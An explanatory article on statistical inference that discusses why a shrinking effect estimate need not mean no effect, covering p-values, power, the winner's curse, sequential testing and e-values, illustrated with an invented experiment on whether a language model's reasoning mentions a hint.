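# When a Shrinking Effect Estimate Means There Is No Effect

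## The question and a worked example

An effect estimate is the size of a difference or association computed from the available data, such as how much faster patients recover on a drug or how many more questions a language model answers correctly after a change of prompt. Researchers never observe the true effect directly. Estimates vary around it, widely when there are few data and less as data accumulate, so a promising early result often shrinks. This may mean that there is no effect, but a real effect that chance had exaggerated early on would shrink in the same way, and so might an effect that matters but that the study was poorly equipped to detect.

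Telling these cases apart requires a few statistical terms, which are easier to learn from an example. The following example and its numbers are invented.

### An invented experiment

A researcher gives a language model multiple-choice questions, each containing a hint at the answer, and reads the reasoning the model writes before answering. The outcome is whether that reasoning mentions the hint. Such tests bear on faithfulness, the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what determined its answer. The model answers every question twice, once with the ordinary prompt and once with a changed prompt that the researcher hopes will make it mention the hint more often.

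Each question scores +1 if the reasoning mentions the hint only under the changed prompt, −1 if it does so only under the ordinary prompt, and 0 if the two runs agree. The effect estimate, in percentage points, is the average score times 100. If 9 questions out of 50 gain a mention and 3 lose one, the net gain is 6 in 50, or +12 points.

Scoring the difference question by question makes this a paired comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, because some questions are easy or hard for both models and taking the difference removes that shared variation. The same reasoning applies when comparing two prompts on the same questions.

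Suppose that a quarter of the questions change between the two runs. The standard deviation of the scores, which measures how far single questions typically lie from the average, is then about 50 points (the square root of a quarter is a half). This amount of noise is realistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many evaluations the variance of the paired difference is close to A(1 − A), where A is one model's accuracy. This gives a standard deviation of 50 points at 50% accuracy and 30 points at 90%. Wang scored correct answers, not mentions of a hint, so a real study of hint mentions would have to measure its own standard deviation.

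The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool. Another draw would have given a somewhat different average, and the SE measures how different. To get it, divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions, n:

SE = 50 / √n percentage points

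Because of the square root, four times as many questions only halve the SE.

The 95% interval runs from 1.96 SEs below the estimate to 1.96 SEs above it. The z-value is the estimate divided by its SE, that is, its distance from zero in standard errors.

The table shows two ways the experiment could go. Both start at +12 points on 50 questions, and each row includes the questions from the rows above it.

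| Questions (n) | SE | Series A: estimate | 95% interval | z | Series B: estimate | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | +12 | −1.9 to +25.9 | 1.70 | +12 | −1.9 to +25.9 | 1.70 |
| 200 | 3.5 | +4 | −2.9 to +10.9 | 1.13 | +5 | −1.9 to +11.9 | 1.41 |
| 800 | 1.8 | +1 | −2.5 to +4.5 | 0.57 | +4 | +0.5 to +7.5 | 2.26 |
| 3,200 | 0.9 | +0.5 | −1.2 to +2.2 | 0.57 | +4 | +2.3 to +5.7 | 4.53 |

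The researcher has to choose the smallest effect of interest rather than derive it from the data. Before collecting any data, the researcher decided that a change of less than 5 points in either direction would not be worth acting on, so the smallest effect of interest is 5 points.

At 200 questions the two series differ by one point, a net difference of two questions. No one could tell from either row which series it came from. By 3,200 questions series A has fallen to half a point, while series B has leveled off at a third of its first value.

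The "95%" means that about 95% of the intervals from many valid studies would contain the true effect, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016). Any single interval either contains it or does not. The intervals also depend on accurate standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the true SE in series B at 800 questions were double the 1.8 in the table, the z-value would drop from 2.3 to 1.1 and the interval would include zero again.

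### Null hypotheses, p-values and two kinds of error

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the true effect is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from what the null hypothesis predicts as the observed data, if that hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. In the first row of the table, p is about 0.09, so if changing the prompt had no effect, about 9 in 100 studies of this size would still produce an estimate at least 12 points from zero in either direction.

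Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, which here means a z-value above 1.96 or below -1.96. Series A never reaches significance, with p-values of 0.09, 0.26, 0.57 and 0.57. Series B reaches it at 800 questions, where p is about 0.02.

People often overinterpret p-values. In 2016, the American Statistical Association issued six principles on p-values, which Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists. Two matter here: a p-value measures neither the probability that a hypothesis is true nor the size of an effect.

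A test can produce a false alarm (Type I error), which is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, or a miss (Type II error), which is a non-significant result when the null hypothesis is false. The 0.05 threshold holds the false alarm rate to 5%, but only if the researcher fixed the number of questions in advance and tested once. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies with no true effect in which the researcher tested up to 100 times along the way and stopped at the first p below 0.05. False alarms occurred in 37.6% of these studies. Testing four times, as in the table, would raise the rate by less, but it would still exceed 5%. The threshold doesn't limit the rate of misses, which depends on how large the true effect is and how many questions the researcher asks.

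### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

The opening estimate of +12 is not significant, and its interval reaches almost to +26. It would be odd to say this shows no effect, since a true effect of 20 points would also fit the data. Greenland and colleagues explain that a large p-value means the data are not unusual under the null hypothesis, but they would also not be unusual under many other hypotheses. The hypothesis that fits best is that the effect equals the estimate, here 12 points. They also describe two trials that both find a difference of exactly 3, with standard errors of 2 and 1 and p-values of 0.13 and 0.003. A reader who sorts results by significance would call the trials contradictory, although they found the same difference.

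This mistake has done harm in medicine. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding, the drug octreotide and a procedure called sclerotherapy. The investigators enrolled 100 patients, although they had calculated that they needed 1,800. Even if the difference they cared about had been real, they would have had only a 5% chance of a significant result, about the same as the chance of a false positive when there is no difference. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland also discuss streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Only 5 of 24 trials reached significance, but the trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Doctors were slow to appreciate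 the drug because most of the individual trials had looked like failures.

The habit persists. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles published in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76% to 85% of psychology articles that discuss a non-significant finding treat it as the absence of an effect, and that only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the effect exists and the study failed to find it. Their strict coding counted phrases such as "the groups were similar", so the higher estimate includes some loose wording as well as real confusion. The estimate is still 54% to 62% when they count only articles that make an explicit claim about the population.

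Confidence intervals make people somewhat less likely to read a non-significant result as "no effect". *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people read statistics. In research on Australian students, 39% made this mistake when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw an interval.

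### Three readings of a fall

With these terms in place, a falling estimate has three possible readings.

- **Near zero.** The true effect is smaller than the smallest effect of interest, and the early estimate was mostly luck. Series A ends here, with an interval from −1.2 to +2.2, well inside 5 points on either side of zero.
- **Real but smaller.** The true effect differs from zero but is well below what the first data suggested. Series B ends here.
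- **A missed signal.** The true effect is large enough to matter and the study failed to establish it, because there were too few questions or because the measurement was poor.

A researcher in series A who gives up on the new prompt after 200 questions could be missing a real effect. The estimate has dropped from 12 to 4 and the z-value is 1.13, but the interval still reaches +10.9, more than twice the smallest effect of interest. More questions would settle the matter, unless the software that checks the reasoning overlooked most mentions of the hint. In that case, the estimate would stay small however many questions the model answered.

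The final interval for Series B, +2.3 to +5.7, excludes zero but includes 5, the researcher's threshold for an effect that matters. The change of prompt therefore has an effect, but it may be too small to matter. A true effect of 4 points, for example, would be real but below the threshold. "Near zero" and "real but smaller" can both be true of the same effect, because whether an effect differs from zero and whether it is big enough to care about are separate questions.

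In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a network of researchers, published its attempt to repeat 100 psychology experiments, 97 of which had originally given significant results. Only 36% of those 97 gave significant results again, and the effects were on average half their original size. In *Science is not a signal detection problem*, Wilson, Harris and Wixted (2020) describe two interpretations: either most of the original findings were false, or most were true but smaller than reported. The halved average is consistent with both, because it would be the same if every effect had halved or if half had vanished and the rest had held up. Wilson and colleagues favour the second interpretation, based on simulations and further analyses of the replication data. However, their simulations assume that true effects spread continuously upwards from zero, with no cluster at zero itself, and they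 count a finding as true if its effect is in the right direction, however negligible.

### Exactly zero and too small to matter

Their assumption is an old one. Wilson and colleagues quote the psychologists Paul Meehl and Jacob Cohen and the statistician John Tukey, who all held that the null hypothesis, taken literally, is practically never true. Tukey said that the effects of A and B are always different "for some decimal place". A later paper, *Theoretical false positive psychology* (Wilson, Harris and Wixted, 2022), attributes this to countless nuisance factors, which can introduce small effects of no theoretical interest. *Null regions* makes the same point about experiments, where a manipulation may have some effect even if the variable the researcher meant to manipulate has none. In the invented experiment, the new prompt might be longer, and the extra length alone might shift the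 rate of mentions by a tenth of a point.

If that is so, "Is the effect exactly zero?" is a poor question, because the answer is known in advance and enough data will always confirm it. With roughly 960,000 questions, a true effect of a tenth of a point would be statistically significant about half the time.

Oakes (1975) disputed this premise in *On the Alleged Falsity of the Null Hypothesis*, arguing that the null hypothesis is probably false in general when researchers compare groups that people have sorted themselves into, but not in true experiments. When two sets of answers come from the same language model with the same prompt, the true difference between them is exactly zero by construction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this sort as a check on its method. If the prompts differ, the average effect would be exactly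 zero only if the gains and losses over all possible questions cancelled perfectly. That seems unlikely, though no experiment could rule it out.

An experiment could not confirm it either. Lakens, in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, points out that no one can show that an effect is exactly zero, because estimates from finite samples vary around the true value. Data can show only that an effect is smaller than some stated size. Patra and Jha illustrate the difference with a reading app that a school district will buy only if it raises scores by at least 0.2 standard deviations. A trial with 100 pupils per group finds a gain of 0.30, and one with 10,000 per group finds a gain of 0.03. Both give p = 0.034. The small trial leaves open whether the app is worth buying. The large one shows that the gain is not zero but is far too small to justify the cost.

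The objection that effects are hardly ever exactly zero therefore counts against the claim that "there is no effect", but not against the claim that "the effect is too small to matter". Whether an effect is exactly zero does matter in some subjects (any true effect in an experiment on extrasensory perception would be remarkable), but not when choosing between prompts. To support the weaker claim, researchers need to set a smallest effect of interest before they have the data, which an equivalence test can then use as its margin. They rarely do so, and Murphy and colleagues found no case of it in the 599 articles they examined.

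## Why an estimate falls as the sample grows

When a promising result fades, people often conclude that there was never anything there. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. The first estimate was large.
2. The estimate shrank toward zero as more data came in.
3. When the true effect is zero, estimates shrink toward zero as more data come in.

The conclusion is that the true effect is zero. All three premises hold in both series A and series B, but series B levels off at 4 points. The argument needs a fourth premise, which people rarely state, that the estimate would not have shrunk if the effect had been real.

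Both series start at +12 on 50 questions. The estimate at 200 questions is lower whenever the next 150 questions average less than 12 points, and that average has an SE of 4.1. This happens about 99.8% of the time if the true effect is zero and about 97.5% of the time if it is 4 points. A fall therefore raises the odds of no effect over a 4-point effect by only about 2%.

The fall is evidence against larger effects. If the true effect were 12 points, the estimate would be as likely to rise as to fall, so a fall favors an effect of zero or 4 points over one of 12 by about two to one. The effect is probably smaller than the first estimate, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it is zero.

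### How estimates of zero and real effects behave

If the true effect is zero, the estimate is entirely sampling error. Its absolute value averages 0.8 standard errors (SE), or more exactly √(2/π) SE if the errors follow a normal distribution. Since the SE is 50/√n, quadrupling the number of questions halves the typical estimate. The average absolute z-value, however, stays at 0.8 whether there are 50 questions or 3,200.

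If the effect is real, the estimate settles near the true value while the SE keeps shrinking, so z eventually grows with the square root of n. The table gives the average size of the estimate and of z, ignoring sign, over many imagined studies.

| Questions (n) | SE | True effect 0: estimate | True effect 0: z | True effect 4: estimate | True effect 4: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
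| 200 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 3,200 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

At 50 questions the two cases are almost indistinguishable, and the typical estimate falls in both as the sample grows. They separate only once the SE is well below 4 points. The two invented series follow the same pattern. Between 800 and 3,200 questions, the estimate in series A halves from 1 to 0.5 and z stays at 0.57, while the estimate in series B stays at 4 and z doubles from 2.26 to 4.53.

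Patra and Jha use the same arithmetic in reverse. An estimate equals z times its SE, and the SE shrinks as n grows, so if z stays fixed, the estimate must shrink toward zero. Their two reading-app trials could therefore have the same p-value, although one had a hundred times as many pupils as the other and found a tenth of the gain.

A z-value that stays near 1 still does not prove that the effect is zero. A true effect of half a point would give an average z of 0.57 at 3,200 questions, which matches series A, and that average would reach 2 only at about 40,000 questions. The flat z-values in series A do, however, rule out an effect several times larger than the final SE of 0.9.

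### Why the path adds nothing

Series A's fall from 12 to 4 to 1 to 0.5 adds no evidence beyond the final estimate of 0.5.

Suppose the researcher writes each of the 3,200 scores on a card. In series A there might be 408 cards marked +1, 392 marked −1 and 2,400 marked 0, a net gain of 16, or half a point. If the questions are independent draws from one population, every order of these cards is equally likely, whatever the true effect is. The true effect influences how many cards of each kind there are, but once those numbers are known, the order gives no further information about the effect. A run of gains among the first 50 cards produces a falling estimate and a run of losses would have produced a rising one, but both would end at 0.5 with the same SE and support the same conclusions about the effect.

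Statisticians call such a summary sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, the final estimate and its SE are together sufficient. Here the scores take only three values, but with hundreds of questions the estimate and SE are still very nearly sufficient.

If the later questions are harder than the earlier ones, or the provider updates the model halfway through, the results no longer come from one population, and their order can be informative. A falling estimate may then mean that the effect itself differs between batches.

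### What the new data say alone

Each row's running estimate includes all the earlier questions, so the rows look more alike than the new results behind them are. Series A had a net gain of 8 questions out of 200 (+4 points) and later 8 out of 800 (+1 point), so the 600 added questions contributed a net gain of zero. The next table shows each batch separately.

| Questions | SE of the batch | Series A: batch average | Series B: batch average |
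|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 7.1 | +12 | +12 |
| 51–200 | 4.1 | +1.3 | +2.7 |
| 201–800 | 2.0 | 0 | +3.7 |
| 801–3,200 | 1.0 | +0.3 | +4.0 |

After the first batch, neither series declines. Series A moves between 0 and 1.3, and series B rises slightly. The running estimates fall because an unusually high first batch makes up a shrinking share of the total.

A lucky start keeps inflating a pooled estimate, though by less as the sample grows. If the first m questions come out b points too high, they add b × m/n points to the estimate after n questions. With a true effect of zero, the +12 from the first 50 questions adds 3 points at 200 questions, 0.75 at 800 and 0.19 at 3,200. In series A, all of the +1 at 800 questions comes from the first 200. This contribution falls as 1/n, faster than the SE, so it eventually stops mattering, but many studies end long before that.

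Whether the researcher should drop the first 50 questions depends on why the study continued. If it would have run to 3,200 questions regardless of what the first 50 showed, the pooled estimate is correct on average and uses all the data. Dropping the first 50 because their result was high would make the estimate too low on average. But if the researcher continued only because the first 50 looked promising, they are not a fair sample of what 50 questions tend to show.

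### Selection and the winner's curse

Researchers rarely choose which results to follow up at random. Suppose a team tries many prompts on 50 questions each and pursues only those with a significantly positive result. With a standard error of 7.1 points, an estimate must be above 13.9 points to be significant.

If all the prompts are useless, 2.5% of them qualify by chance, and their estimates average 16.5 points. If every prompt has a true effect of 4 points, about 8.2% qualify, and their estimates average 17.1. The two averages are close because the threshold for qualifying is far above both true values. In either case, an estimate qualifies only if chance raises it a lot, and most that qualify are just above the threshold.

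The estimates from the new questions average 0 for the useless prompts and 4 for the others, and in both groups more than 99% of the follow-ups produce a lower estimate than the pilot did. When the pilot and new questions are pooled, for 800 in total, the average estimate falls from 16.5 to 1.0 for the useless prompts and from 17.1 to 4.8 for the others. The team would see a large drop in either case, so they would have to use the level the estimate falls to, rather than the drop itself, to tell which kind of prompt they had. The pooled figure of 4.8 is still 0.8 points too high because it includes the selected pilot, but the average over the 750 new questions doesn't have this bias.

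This is called the winner's curse. Estimates that attract attention because they are large are, on average, too large. The factor by which they overstate the true effect is called the exaggeration, and it is about 4.3 for a pilot of 50 questions when the true effect is 4 points.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) shows how exaggeration depends on a study's power, the probability that its test detects an effect of a stated size. It defines the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the statistically significant estimates, ignoring sign, divided by the size of the true effect. At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and below 10% a significant estimate also has a real chance of having the wrong sign.

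One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035 and a standard error of about 8.1 points. Vote swings in recent American presidential campaigns had been small, so they took 2 points as the largest plausible effect. If the true effect were that size, the study would have had 6% power, and a significant result would exaggerate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

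In another example, a much larger survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for the other parents. The standard error was 3.3 points, so no estimate below about 6.5 points could have been significant, while the literature on sex ratios suggests that any true difference is well under 1 point. Gelman and Carlin calculated an exaggeration factor of 8 if the true difference is 1 point, 25 if it is 0.3 points and 77 if it is 0.1 points. They estimate that researchers would need at least a million parents to study a difference of 0.1 points.

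These figures depend on an assumed true effect, which has to come from outside the study. A significant estimate from a small sample is bound to be large, so a power calculation based on the study's own estimate will make the study look adequately powered.

Gelman (2016) later wrote, in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type*, that he would not typically use these calculations himself, because he does not want to summarize results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, finds this surprising, since the original paper recommended the calculations both before and after data collection. They disagree about what researchers should routinely compute, but the exaggeration follows from arithmetic if people select results by significance.

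Without selection, a small study's estimate is noisy but as likely to be too low as too high. *Should we be skeptical of a "large" effect size* reports simulations of two-group experiments with 10, 20 or 100 subjects per group and no significance filter. The typical estimate, ignoring its sign, was inflated only when power was below about 20%. With a true effect of 0.05 standard deviations and 10 subjects per group, it was six times the true effect, because the estimates scattered widely on both sides of zero and almost all were larger in magnitude than the effect itself. With a true effect of 0.5, the typical estimate was about right at every sample size. So a large estimate from a small study is suspect mainly when the true effect is likely to be tiny or when the estimate was selected for being large.

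### Planning a study from a pilot

Researchers who use an inflated pilot estimate to plan the main study will also make that study too small. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the true effect, so a study planned around a threefold overestimate will have one-ninth of the questions it needs. A study has 80% power when the true effect is about 2.8 SEs. A researcher who assumed the opening estimate of +12 was correct would therefore plan for about 136 questions. If the true effect is 4, the study needs about 1,225, and one with 136 would give a non-significant result roughly 85% of the time.

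Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, argue that pilot estimates are usually too noisy to be useful for planning a study. They imagine a pilot in which 94% of 100 treated patients survive, compared with 90% of 100 untreated patients. The estimated effect is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.04, so the data are compatible with any effect from −0.04 to 0.12. If the true effect is 0.01, a study planned around 0.04 would need to be 16 times larger to have the power its designers expect. This holds even if nobody selected the pilot for its promising result.

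Gelman and colleagues add that looking up the effect in published studies is also a problem, because significant results are more likely to be published. They suggest starting from the effect a treatment would have when it works as intended, then allowing for people in whom it works less well or not at all. For a direct intervention in medicine or social science, their default is a quarter of the initial figure. This is a rule of thumb, and they tried the general approach on only three researchers, but correcting downward seems right.

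*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) illustrates the consequences with a hypothetical drug. In a small trial, the drug appears to cut the rate of some event by 35%. Researchers use that figure to plan a confirmatory trial with 500 patients. The true reduction is 8%, and 500 patients are far too few to detect it. The result is not significant, and everyone says the first result failed to replicate, even though the drug works a little.

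### Declines across published studies

Published effects can also shrink as studies of a question accumulate, a tendency researchers call the "decline effect." Gelman and Carlin suspect that filtering by significance explains much of this decline in medical research.

Journals filter results, as laboratories do. Studies with striking or significant results are published more often than others, a tendency called publication bias. Patra and Jha cite a comparison of ordinary psychology articles with Registered Reports, which journals accept based on the study plan, before the results are known. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports. The two kinds of article may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't directly measure publication bias, but it is hard to explain without some selection.

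Selection also makes confidence intervals less reliable. Patra and Jha report an analysis of 23,551 randomized trials in the Cochrane Database, a collection of medical reviews. Among trials with p-values between 0.001 and 0.05, the 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 90% of the time.

Estimates fell unusually steeply in research on how ocean acidification affects fish. Seawater becomes more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide, and studies published in 2009 and 2010 reported that this severely disrupted fish behavior. Clements, Sundin and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-analysis reveals an extreme "decline effect" in the impacts of ocean acidification*, collected 91 studies. They measured each effect as the logarithm of the ratio between the behavior of exposed and unexposed fish, ignoring its direction. The average fell from above 5 in the first two years, a ratio of more than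 about 150 to 1, to below 0.5 after 2015, a ratio of less than about 1.6 to 1.

Clements and colleagues checked whether the effect had declined because later studies used more cold-water species, more behaviors unrelated to smell, or more older fish, all of which might be less sensitive. The decline persisted when they restricted the data to warm-water species, to smell or to larvae. Small samples looked like a better explanation, since 13 of the 15 studies with average effects above 1 had fewer than 30 fish per treatment. The strongest effects had also appeared in high-impact journals. When they removed the 41 studies co-written by a lead investigator of the first papers, the decline from 2012 to 2019 was no longer visible.

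They concluded that acidification has a negligible direct effect on fish behavior. The decline alone doesn't support that conclusion, and other biologists objected. Munday (2022), in *Reanalysis shows there is not an extreme decline effect*, accepts that effects declined but argues that the dataset omitted some recent studies with strong effects. Including them raises the 2019 average from 0.09 to 0.36. Clements, Sundin and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme original data yield extreme decline effects*, reply that the decline is still one of the strongest in ecology and comes mainly from extreme early results by particular authors.

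Esbaugh (2023) makes the most relevant objection here in *Recalibrating the significance of the decline effect in fish ocean acidification research*. Esbaugh accepts the decline but notes that, even without 2009 and 2010, the data correspond to an average reduction of 35% in the fishes' responses, which would matter a great deal if it affected survival. The early effects were so large that even a small fraction of them could be important.

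Some of the 35% could also be noise, because it comes from effect sizes that ignore direction. These average more than zero even if every true effect is zero, just as the typical estimate in the invented experiment is 0.8 SE. Esbaugh points to physiological evidence that does not depend on the average, such as recordings from the olfactory nerves of sea bass. Still, neither the steepness of the decline nor its starting point can show how large the remaining effect is, or whether it matters to fish.

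In a less dramatic literature, a real effect appears to have survived a collapse in its estimate. *Aging and Economic Preferences* combines studies of whether older adults discount delayed rewards less than younger ones. The first study, from 1994, found a correlation of −0.72 between age and discounting. The second, in 2002, found +0.30, and the pooled estimate shrank to −0.19 with a p-value of 0.77. The interval for the pooled correlation ran from −6.66 to +6.28, far beyond the possible range of −1 to 1, but someone reading the literature at that point might well have concluded that there was no effect. With more studies, the estimate stayed close to zero, and recently the small negative association became statistically significant. This looks like series B, though publication bias could also produce a small association.

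Declines as steep as the one in fish research are unusual. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)* examined 87 meta-analyses (statistical combinations of many studies) in ecology and evolutionary biology. Effects declined significantly over time in 13 and non-significantly in another 54. The average slope was small (−0.006), but its 95% interval excluded zero.

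### Looking at the data more than once

Selection can also happen within a single study. A researcher who tests after every batch and stops at the first significant result picks a moment when the estimate happens to be high. Since z does not shrink as the data accumulate, each test gives it another chance to cross 1.96. If the true effect is zero and the researcher tests at 50, 200, 800 and 3,200 questions, about one study in six will produce a false positive, compared with one in twenty for a single test.

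The chance of a false alarm rises with each additional look at the data. Patra and Jha's 37.6% false alarm rate came from simulated trials in which researchers tested the data after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000. The rate had already reached 19.5% by 100 pupils per group, whereas a single test at the end gave 5.1%. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) found similar rates in simulated surveys where respondents choose between pairs of hypothetical candidates. Testing after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500, gave false alarms in about 35% of the surveys for a single effect and 38% for a joint test of three effects.

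How often the researcher looks affects the false alarm rate, even though sufficiency means the path adds nothing to the final estimate and its SE. The evidence about the effect in a given dataset is the same whatever the stopping rule, and Patra and Jha note that a Bayesian posterior (the probabilities assigned to possible effects after seeing the data) does not depend on that rule. But a false alarm rate describes how often a procedure goes wrong over all the studies it could produce, and a procedure with four chances to stop goes wrong more often than a procedure with one.

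#### Planned looks

The simplest fix is to decide in advance when to look at the results and divide the 5% false-positive rate among those looks. With four looks, the researcher could require p below 0.0125 at each one. Series B would then not meet the threshold at 800 questions, where p is about 0.02, but would easily meet it at 3,200.

Group-sequential designs, which are common in clinical trials, do this more efficiently by accounting for the overlap in data between successive looks. Patra and Jha describe an O'Brien–Fleming design with one interim look, which requires p below about 0.005 for significance halfway through, or below about 0.048 at the end. The early threshold is so strict that the final one can stay close to the usual 0.05. These designs limit false positives only if researchers keep to the planned looks.

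#### E-values and confidence sequences

Researchers who want to check their data whenever they like can use e-values. An e-value is the amount a gambler would hold after starting with 1 unit and betting repeatedly against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if it were true. If it is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A researcher can therefore reject the null hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20, however often they check, and keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%.

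Zampieri (2026), in *Sequential Randomization Tests Using e-values*, shows how the betting works in a trial that assigns patients to treatment or control by the equivalent of a coin toss. Suppose that 35 of 100 treated patients and 40 of 99 control patients have died so far, and the next patient also dies. Deaths have been more common in the control group, so the gambler stakes 52.7% of the money on "control" and 47.3% on "treatment". The patient was in the control group, so the money is multiplied by 0.527/0.5, a gain of 5.4%. If the treatment does nothing, a death gives no clue to the patient's group, and such bets break even on average. If the treatment works, the gambler tends to win and the money builds up.

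In Patra and Jha's simulation, an e-value procedure gave false alarms in 2.2% of the trials, compared with 37.6% for unadjusted testing. The procedure guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% even if a study never ends, and its rate here was lower partly because the trials stopped at 1,000 pupils per group.

The e-value procedure's drawback is that it takes longer to establish real effects. With a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, it had detected the effect in 21% of trials by 200 pupils per group, while a single test planned for that size would have detected it in 52%. By 1,000 pupils per group, the e-value procedure had detected it in 92%. Zampieri's method for trials with yes-or-no outcomes has a similar drawback. It found the effect a little under half the time in trials large enough for a conventional test to have 80% power.

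A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. The 95% guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds at one planned sample size. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals, one for each sample size, and in 95% of studies every interval in the series contains the true effect. Researchers can watch the interval narrow and stop when they have learned enough. Molitor and colleagues point out that researchers can stop when the interval reaches a set width, whether or not it excludes zero. This rule is useful when researchers suspect that an effect is near zero, because a study that stops early only for a significant result will never stop early to report that an effect is small.

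These methods control the rate of false positives, but they do not remove the winner's curse. When a study stops early because its estimate is high, that estimate still tends to be too high. Patra and Jha say that estimates from group-sequential trials need a correction for this reason.

#### Extending a study

The researcher in series A has good reason to ask more questions, because the estimate after 200 questions is +4 and its interval reaches +10.9. The researcher can keep the total false alarm rate within 5% by following a rule written down beforehand, such as testing at 200 questions, continuing to 800 if the result is not significant, and requiring p below 0.025 both times.

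If there was no such rule, the researcher can still test the new questions separately. The decision to continue depended only on the first 200 questions, so questions 201 to 800 are a fresh sample. An ordinary test of them keeps its 5% false alarm rate as long as the researcher decided to ask 600 more before asking any of them. In series A, the new questions average 0, with an interval from −4.0 to +4.0. In series B, they average +3.7, with an interval from −0.3 to +7.7 and a p-value of 0.07. Without the first 200 questions, the series B result is no longer significant at this point, although the effect is real.

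## Power: what a study could have detected

With an SE of about 2.0 points, a test of the 600 new questions in series B has only 50% power to detect a 4-point effect, so it would miss an effect of that size half the time.

The same 600 questions have 17% power to detect a 2-point effect and 69% power to detect a 5-point effect, so the statement that a study "has 80% power" is incomplete without an effect size.

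### Computing power

For a true effect δ and a two-sided test at the 5% level,

power = Φ(δ/SE − 1.96) + Φ(−δ/SE − 1.96)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The left-hand term is the chance of a significant estimate in the right direction. The other is the chance of a significant estimate in the wrong direction, which is negligible unless power is very low.

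The minimum detectable effect is the true effect that a design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Since 80% of estimates fall above a point 0.84 SEs below the true effect, and an estimate must reach 1.96 SEs to be significant, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 SEs from zero:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × SE

In the invented experiment, the smallest effect of interest was 5 points.

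| Questions (n) | SE | Smallest significant estimate | Power to detect 5 points | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 13.9 | 11% | 20 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 29% | 10 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 81% | 5 |
| 3,200 | 0.9 | 1.7 | nearly 100% | 2.5 |

An estimate can be significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect. Series B's estimate of 4 points at 800 questions is an example. A study can also detect a true effect below the minimum, but less reliably. At 800 questions, the power to detect a true effect of 4 points is 62%.

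To plan a study, the researcher solves for the number of questions, where SD is the standard deviation of the scores:

n = (2.8 × SD / δ)²

With an SD of 50 and a δ of 5, the required sample is 784 questions. This calculation is accurate only if the assumed noise is accurate. If the true SE at 800 questions were double the figure in the table, the power to detect 5 points would be 29% instead of 81%.

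Many designs have no simple formula for power, but researchers can estimate it by simulation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on comparing language-processing models, describes the steps. The researcher chooses a statistical test, a sample size, and a process that could generate data like the study's. A computer then generates many datasets of that size and runs the test on each. The estimated power is the share of datasets that give a significant result.

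Power also shows in advance whether a non-significant result could be informative. If the true effect is zero, a study gives a non-significant result 95% of the time. If it is 5 points, a study with 200 questions still does so 71% of the time, so such a result would barely favor one possibility over the other. With 800 questions the figure is 19%, and a non-significant result would be five times as likely under no effect as under a 5-point effect. A researcher who can afford only 200 questions can therefore know before asking any of them that a null result will settle little. (A significant result would probably be exaggerated.)

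### Observed power

Researchers often calculate power after a non-significant result to find out whether the study failed because it was too small. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) notes that some writers treat "post hoc power" and "observed power" as synonyms and others do not. Here, observed power means power calculated as if the true effect equaled the study's estimate.

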